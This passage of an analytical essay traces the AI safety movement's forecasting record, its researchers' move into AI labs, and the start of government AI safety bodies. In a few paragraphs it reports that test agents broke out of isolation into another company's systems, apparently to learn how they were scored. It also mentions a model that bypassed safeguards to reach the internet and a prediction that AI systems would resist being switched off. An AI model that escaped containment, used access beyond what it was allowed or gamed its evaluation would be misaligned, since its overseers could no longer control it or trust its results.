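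Independent checks on the claims of alignment papers may be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, examined ten such papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance. Four tested worst cases, all in areas where such tests are the subject of the research. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Navaie coded all ten himself and calls the exercise a pilot. With so few papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

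His measure also puts new work at a disadvantage, since a paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it reports for the first time. He did not code ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and he says independent replication is uncommon in that field too. The pilot therefore does not show that AI safety researchers check each other's work less than their critics do.

Navaie argues that safety researchers should check their work more than other machine learning researchers do. Most machine learning researchers want to show that a system can do something, and for that 99.9 per cent success is excellent. A safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, so the remaining 0.1 per cent is what matters. He proposes eight principles, including publishing plans in advance, reporting failures, keeping a register of what remains uncertain, and commissioning at least one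 hostile replication of any major safety claim. He concedes that no finite set of tests could prove a general-purpose system safe.

The principles would make it harder for companies to overstate how safe their products are and for campaigners to overstate the danger. But they would be expensive, and researchers who expect very powerful AI within two years are unlikely to wait for a hostile replication. Navaie recognises that anyone who adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage, so he looks to journals, funders and other institutions to introduce them.

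### Predictions and outcomes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Weinel cites, says laypeople can use past performance, among other things, to choose between experts. AI safety's advocates have been making predictions for over two decades, and four of their dated predictions have a mixed record.

The worst prediction concerned timing. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team built no such AI. The institute still hoped to build one itself when it made the prediction, so the error is also evidence of how badly its founders then understood the engineering.

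In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small one, could race ahead of everyone else once its system began improving itself. Hanson expected gains to be spread across many organisations. So far Hanson has been closer to the truth, since several companies have built similarly capable models within months of each other, using enormous amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky can reply that he was describing a later stage, when a system can redesign itself without much help, so his prediction could still come true.

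AI safety advocates made better predictions about how goal-seeking systems would behave. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and gather resources unless its designers took special care. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated while the company tested their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

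The break-in confirms one part of Omohundro's prediction, because the systems used somebody else's computers to pursue their task although nobody had asked them to. It does not show that the agents wanted to survive or hold power, and it happened during a hacking test, where break-ins are less surprising. People also found the attack and moved to contain the agents, as sceptics had said they would. But the incident counts against Etzioni's reassurance that intelligence need not bring autonomy, because companies have since chosen to build autonomous systems.

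The remaining prediction concerns the pace of progress. In February 2022 Christiano published an estimate of 8 per cent for the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. He reported that Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's by a factor of at least two, which is not much evidence from a single event, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Mainstream researchers have also revised their expectations. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2024, their median date for machines outdoing people at every task became 19 years earlier.

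AI safety researchers have shown some skill at describing how capable systems misbehave and very little at predicting when those systems will arrive. Anyone can make a movement's record look better or worse by choosing which predictions to count, so a fairer test would score every prediction that both sides made before a fixed date. Even a good score would be only weak evidence for the prediction of human extinction, which remains unresolved. People who waited for it to come true would not survive to use the result.

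### When to trust one's own reasoning

Someone who finds the AI safety argument convincing but learns that most experts ignore it has to decide whom to believe. Two writers gave opposite answers in 2017. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, argued that people should usually give almost no weight to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should adopt the view that experts would hold under an idealised consensus. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argued that people can sometimes tell that a group of experts has failed, and should then trust their own reasoning.

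A small calculation shows the appeal of Lewis's position. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question a specialist is right 80 per cent of the time and an amateur 60 per cent. The probability that the specialist is right and the amateur wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When they disagree, the specialist is therefore right about 73 per cent of the time. If a second, independent specialist sides with the first, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. An amateur who knows this should bet against their own opinion, however convincing it feels.

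Yudkowsky compares expert communities to markets. Ordinary investors rarely beat the stock market, because anyone who notices a wrong price can make money by correcting it. In some other fields nobody gains by correcting a mistake, so the mistake survives. His best-known example is his wife's winter depression, which a standard light box had not cured. He filled their home with far more light and she improved, although he could find no study that had tried it. The case involved one patient and no control, but it illustrates the kind of gap he means.

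His argument applies quite well to AI safety in 2010. A machine learning researcher could not win a grant or a promotion by investigating whether machines might escape control decades later, so the profession's silence was weak evidence that this would not happen. If specialists had never studied the question, the 80 per cent did not apply to them. Their opinions were also not independent, since most had the same training and had lived through the same cycles of hype.

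Showing that experts have neglected a question does not show that the outsider has answered it. It lowers the experts' 80 per cent without raising the amateur's 60. Believers in quack medicine, for example, are sometimes right that doctors have no incentive to test their cures, but that does not show that the cures work. Lewis thinks that people in Yudkowsky's circle overrate their ability to spot when experts have failed in this way, and the 2001 forecast supports his view.

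Lewis's modesty also leaves room for research on unpopular ideas. He distinguishes between what someone concludes from the arguments alone and what they should believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. A researcher can therefore work on a minority idea for years, and tell others about it, while admitting that it is probably wrong. By this standard, MIRI could have done all of its research, but it should have been much less confident in its conclusions.

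In 2010 the modest position was to treat loss of control as a remote possibility. In 2026 the typical machine learning researcher in AI Impacts' survey gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, so a person who defers to the profession should take the danger seriously. They should also doubt Yudkowsky, who according to Roytburg and Miller holds that any superintelligence built by current methods will escape control and kill everyone. Yudkowsky can reply that the survey is a poor guide because many of its respondents had hardly thought about the question. That is a good reason for a modest person to be less sure of the 10 per cent figure, but not to prefer his figure to a much lower one.

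## What changed when AI safety researchers joined and founded AI companies?

People from the AI safety movement helped found several of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. They reasoned that if someone was going to build very powerful AI, it should be someone who worried about it. Supporters say this gave the critics influence they could never have had from outside, including access to the best models, published safety tests and a say in what the companies release. Others say the companies absorbed their critics and continued as before.

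### Founders and donors

DeepMind started in London in 2010 and, according to Campos and Schiff, was the first company with the stated aim of building AGI. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building AGI, helped the company find funding by introducing two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, and Google bought the company a few years later.

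OpenAI followed in 2015 as a non-profit organisation. Musk took a leading part in founding it, and he, Thiel, Sam Altman and others promised it $1 billion. That year Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI's founders meant to build AGI, make sure that everybody benefited from it, publish their work openly and collaborate with competitors. The organisation later gave up much of this openness, partly because its leaders worried about who might get hold of such a powerful technology, though secrecy also helps a company commercially.

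Amodei and Christiano attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. Campos and Schiff say the movement shifted in 2015 and 2016 away from MIRI and towards Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, who thought the technical problems less intractable than MIRI did and expected AI to improve gradually. The expected pace of improvement affects where a worried researcher should work. If AI improves gradually, a researcher can learn about future systems by studying the best existing ones, which the companies own. If a dangerous system will arrive in a sudden leap, studying earlier systems is less informative, and helping to build them brings the leap nearer.

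### A safety method that sold chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research. Engineers often train a program by rewarding it according to a formula, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg, Jan Leike and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that uses human choices instead. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that fit the person's choices. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that the person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. If the scores are 2 and 1, that probability is e / (1 + e), or about 73 per cent. The robot is then trained using scores from the reward model, which can rate far more attempts than any human could watch. The robot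 learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to make.

The method turned out to be what chatbots needed. After its initial training, a language model only continues a text, so if someone types a question, it may respond with more questions. OpenAI used human feedback to teach its models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

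Human feedback did some of what its inventors wanted, since it got models to pursue aims that nobody could write down as a formula. Its known weakness is that people reward answers that look right and cannot judge work they do not understand. But it also made language models far easier to sell. The movement uses the term "capabilities externality" for this kind of side effect, where safety work speeds up AI and so brings the dangers closer. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the movement, closed one of its main programmes because its leaders could not tell whether it had done more good than harm, given the opportunities it offered to speed up AI.

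Defenders of the work can say that somebody else would soon have found such a useful method. That is quite likely, but if it reduces the inventors' blame for speeding up AI development, it also reduces the credit they can claim for making models safer.

### Anthropic and the "Race to the Top"

Amodei left OpenAI after 2020 to found a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that later gave rise to METR, which evaluates AI systems.

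Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the thinking behind Anthropic. He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI. In his view, a careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

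Amodei admits that a company leading the field can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is well placed to know, but he also has a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left about three months before writing, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He still thinks its founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he describes a gradual change in strategy. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should try to make models more capable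 at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined after the early part of this history, so he must have learned about that part from others.

His explanation does not require bad faith. If a company's staff believe it is more careful than its rivals, they will see keeping it ahead as a good deed, and they will find it harder to justify any precaution that might let a rival overtake it. If the staff of three companies each believe theirs is the most careful, all three will conclude that they ought to go faster, although at most one company can be the most careful. Sharma and Monalisa's opinion article *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* makes the same point about the industry, where each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

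### Money, recruits and a one-sentence statement

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times its grant to MIRI that year, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute that followed within the movement. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over how much attention OpenAI paid to safety. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what would have happened without the grant. But the defenders' argument depends on that influence having been worth something, and the only evidence for that is OpenAI's later history.

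By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field as a whole. (Taillandier and colleagues' lower figure counted only AI research with a safety focus.) According to Transformer, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in the roughly two years after January 2024. If the two totals cover similar grants, its average yearly spending was about two and a half times what it had been before.

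Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate came close to Harvard's. Applications are a poor guide to the number of jobs, however. The size of the field also depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, because many people who now publish safety papers have no tie to the old movement, and company staff may work on safety one year and on new capabilities the next.

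UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. That is about 150 times the two grant totals combined. Transformer notes that the average doctoral student in computer science receives roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Anyone who wanted to study the best models had both a scientific reason and a strong financial reason to join a company.

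Leaders of the AI industry publicly endorsed the movement's views in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Musk and Bengio signed it. Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the risks. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors then signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which set the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2009, the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about such ideas.

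The statement committed its signatories to no particular action. Their companies kept building larger models, and according to Campos and Schiff, the surge of investment that followed shifted power from universities and non-profits to industry.

### What the insiders gained

One effective altruist told Taillandier and colleagues that the main advocates of the movement's causes had no professional background in them and that "everybody is self-taught". That is no longer a fair description of AI safety. People who train models at OpenAI or Anthropic have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, and they can run experiments that MIRI's staff could not have run in 2010. However, Transformer reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do.

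Company safety staff have also published a good deal of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic release a safety report, known as a system card, with each major model. The companies also let in some outside evaluators, and much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from METR's investigation. A firm that only wanted the prestige of employing safety researchers could have published much less. Still, the system cards are the companies' accounts of their own products.

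The best evidence of influence over decisions comes from late 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two delays. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause had set it back against competitors. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, and was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security.

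In remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News points to a note in his essay where he says that smaller research runs continue and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic will also voluntarily try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

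The Race to the Top also had at least one partial success. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators lasting access, much like its employees have, so that they could check whether it followed its safety rules. He compared them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman agreed within hours. In October OpenAI, which had just dismissed its main technical contact with METR, said it was completing contracts with assessors of its own.

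### What they gave up

Researchers who join a company lose some control over what they publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was fairly well insulated and that there was room for research with no commercial use. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022. An anonymous former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. People stopped proposing projects they did not expect to pass review. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

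One or two anonymous accounts cannot show how often this happened. If they are accurate, the effect is hard to detect from outside, because nobody can count papers that researchers never started. Critics such as Summerfield suspect that safety researchers exaggerate bad behaviour in models, but a company's reviewers would push their published work towards understating it.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) cites his complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike moved to Anthropic.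 This is roughly how the Race to the Top should work, with a company that neglects safety losing good people to one that doesn't.

The press also reported that month that departing OpenAI staff had risked losing shares they had already earned if they would not promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public when other routes had failed. These requests suggest that working at the companies had given the signatories limited influence over decisions.

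Anthropic's broken pledge is harder to judge. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zarkesh treats the change as an example of competition weakening safety limits, according to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on his letter.

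There is a sensible argument for the change, which is that if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones will lead. But this was equally true, and equally easy to see, when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The competition had changed since then, and a promise to accept a disadvantage is of little use if the company withdraws it when the disadvantage becomes real. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. The delay counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic could have chosen otherwise, so outsiders cannot base their plans on it.

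Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the AIDS activists who joined their committees. This finding gives little reassurance to the safety researchers who joined AI companies, because they in effect earned their living from those companies and owned shares in them, while the activists had neither tie to drug companies.

### Dissent inside the companies

Critics who joined AI companies were still speaking out in 2026. In July, Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported on an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Stan, they asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, while ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes a request to slow it down so that safety and security can catch up.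 Asking for the ability to slow AI down is a weaker position than asking for a slowdown, and the more than 1,100 signatories probably included people of both opinions.

The employees addressed the government as well as their own managers. Evidently they either did not expect any one company to slow down enough by itself or did not think it would help. This fits Zarkesh's account of competition better than the idea that they had stopped caring.

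In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considered the employees' support new, because people had resigned with similar warnings before but key staff had not publicly backed them while keeping their jobs. It is some credit to Anthropic that its employees felt able to do so.

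A few days later Amodei published his September essay, which took up the employees' phrase. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its own successors, which made progress drastically faster, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, credit Coxon's post and the company heads' calls for a slowdown with a surge of public attention to AI risk. Outside critics' warnings had taken two decades to spread, but these came from people building AI and spread in a week.

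David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the beginning of October. According to Infobae, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the company kept publishing warnings about its models while it trained and released them. An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier responded to his criticisms by saying that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and the September pause supports that reply. thezvi, whose commentary *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* is sympathetic to the dissenters, writes that Robinson is not very worried about extinction. His complaint was about ordinary carelessness and doesn't depend on arguments about superintelligence.

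OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers said in an open letter that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said managers told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had implied he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

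Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the company's full reply. OpenAI said that its investigation had found more than the letter disclosed, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss somebody who leaks its secrets, but an employee whose job is to inform outside investigators must sometimes decide what counts as a secret. Whoever is right, the dismissals give the next employee in that job a reason to tell METR less.

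Axios reports that by the end of November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting in his second essay.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of each account. By joining companies, safety researchers gained better experiments, published tests and, eventually, some delays. They also kept their beliefs, which people who say they were absorbed tend to underrate. But they lost the freedom to act alone on those beliefs, because each of them worked for a company that would fall behind if it stopped and the others did not.

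### Those who stayed outside

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on mathematics but now works mainly on persuading the public and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests outside AI companies. It wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

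Both groups reject the bargain that the company founders made. As Campos and Schiff summarise the dispute, one part of the movement thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic care far more about risk than a company like Meta does, and that it helps to have them in the lead. The other part holds them chiefly responsible for speeding up AI, and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. Critics can also point to a pattern in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The last two were each founded partly to be more trustworthy than the companies already in the race, and each added a competitor.

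The outsiders also reject a plan, popular inside the companies, to develop language models until they can do the safety research themselves. Yudkowsky thinks this will fail and may backfire. The plan requires people to rely on a machine's advice about controlling machines before they know whether they can trust it. Its supporters can reply that a model may be useful for research well before it can deceive anybody, and that people can check much of its work.

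Amodei writes in his September essay that the call for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. In his second essay he adds that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

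He is probably right that researchers would have learned less from a pause in 2023 than from one in 2026. But governments could have used the time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another, none of which required a more dangerous model to study. Eleven weeks after his September essay, Axios noted that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

The outsiders are also in a weak position because they depend on the people they criticise. They cannot examine unreleased models. They know the details of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed its part in it and let METR investigate, and they know what employees fear because employees say so. If every worried researcher had followed MIRI's example and stayed out of the companies, PauseAI would have had less material for its protests.

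### Who is the outsider now?

Amodei is not an outsider in the way the Cumbrian farmers were. He has training, money and the attention of governments, and his view that advanced AI is dangerous is now common among the people who build it. The old defence of unheard critics does not apply to him if he warns the public about a technology that his own company sells.

The warning could still be true and sincere. Collins and Evans would ask whether it is suspiciously self-serving, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of his November essay, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, and one day's trading shows little about the cause. The delay he announced was a real sacrifice. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called his proposed rules "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford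 them and small ones cannot. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers of the September essay ranged from those who saw a marketing ploy before the share sale to those who thought it did not go nearly far enough.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) offers a better way to deal with such a warning because it doesn't depend on guessing Amodei's motives. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to assume that the concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the person proposing the rules runs the leading company. Builders know things that others do not, so their warnings are good evidence that a problem exists, but that is no reason to let them decide what to do about it.

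Someone else therefore has to check, but the obvious candidates have close ties to the companies. Transformer reported that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. It would be hard to find skilled evaluators who had never worked with the companies or taken the movement's money. Transformer, which itself depends on money from Coefficient Giving, found that people generally handle these ties in good faith. Bank supervisors often have friends in banking too, but they work for a regulator and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas AI companies still chose their own evaluators in 2026.

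People who have recently left the companies come closest to the informed outside critic that STS scholars used to defend. Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh know how the work is done, no longer have a manager to please, and have no power over what happens next. Zarkesh says he understood how far his surroundings had shaped his judgement only after he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere. But some former employees still hold shares, most cannot disclose confidential details, and their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months.

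## What changed when AI safety entered government?

AI companies can't drop a government the way they can drop evaluators they chose themselves. In June 2023, however, the British ministry for science and technology employed only one researcher with experience of the most capable models, a doctoral student who had paused his studies. The government had just asked the investor Ian Hogarth to build a team that could test such models. In April he had called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By the end of the year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm from AI, and Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to study the danger.

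### Whom the British government hired

Hogarth's team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published its first progress report that September. The taskforce's seven advisers included Bengio and Christiano. Three others worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The new researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, Russell's centre at Berkeley and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group. Krueger, the professor who had complained about LessWrong's unsupported claims, helped plan the research. The taskforce also partnered with the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which became METR.

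Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". His team was neutral between the companies, but many of its members had presumably joined because they already thought advanced AI might be dangerous.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's recruits had varied specialties. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology, joined to work on tests of social effects. By the end of October, the taskforce had also hired Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms, and Jade Leung, a specialist in governing the most advanced systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

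According to Campos and Schiff's history, the movement shifted much of its effort from technical research to policy after the release of ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023, which helps explain why it was ready. Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy work, and demand surged for a small number of experts. Few other people had thought about how to test a language model for dangerous abilities, so these experts were worth hiring whether or not they were right about extinction. Their experience also gave them a head start in deciding what the tests should look for.

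### The Bletchley summit

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". An international agreement now contained vocabulary that Russell and MIRI had used for years, mostly without the profession's attention.

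The declaration did not mention extinction, and its signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights critically important. But they mostly welcomed existing work elsewhere on those subjects, while agreeing on a new agenda, a research network and further summits for the most capable models. A delegate concerned mainly with bias could support the declaration but would gain less from it than one concerned with the most capable models.

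On the second day a smaller group of governments met the leaders of AI companies to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in that group. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which by May 2024 had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one model before its release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). One of its three research directors was Summerfield, the neuroscientist who later compared research on scheming to the ape-language studies. Because the institute gave a senior post to one of the sharpest critics of AI safety's methods, it is hard to describe as belonging to one tight-knit group.

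### A "doomer" in Washington

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the institute made Christiano its head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" who had once predicted a 50 per cent chance that AI development would end in doom. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he had distinguished between outcomes, giving a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI and a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

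VentureBeat had reported that March, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared his links with effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. Standards writers are right to worry about a colleague with strong prior opinions, but Christiano had also helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. He had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, which nearly all of MIRI's staff lacked in 2016, and few people were better qualified to measure what a model could do. His new colleagues included Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, and Mark Latonero, who had studied technology and human rights.

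### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the evidence, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio became its chair, and the British institute provided the secretariat. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated advisers for the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one. The advisers commented on drafts, and the writers decided what to publish.

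Several contributors to the report are well-known critics of the AI safety movement. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue that AI is a "normal technology" and not a potential superintelligence. Other senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, who had written with Lazar that the field's agenda was too narrow, and Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. They served beside Hinton and Russell. This arrangement comes much closer to Longino's conditions for objectivity than the AAAI panel did, because critics from both sides had a recognised place and equal rank. Contributors did not have to agree with the published report, which carries a notice that it may not represent any contributor's own views.

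In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues tend to give the range of possibilities where experts disagree about the future. They write that by 2030 AI could plausibly stall, keep improving at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They separate dangers that have already caused documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The January 2025 edition treated loss of control in the same way. It reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it, but differing views about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

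This wording is fair to everyone who accepts the question, whether they put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent or 50. It doesn't represent people who think that loss of control is the wrong subject, since no probability expresses that opinion. Bengio and colleagues dealt with that kind of disagreement when they chose what to cover. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition discussed.

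Bengio defends the narrower scope on the grounds that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a separate UN scientific panel can deal with the wider concerns. Those are sensible reasons to divide the work. But the UK government had praised the interim edition for deliberately including different perspectives, and the 2026 edition reflects them more in its choice of contributors than in the subjects it covers. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion.

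### Europe's code of practice

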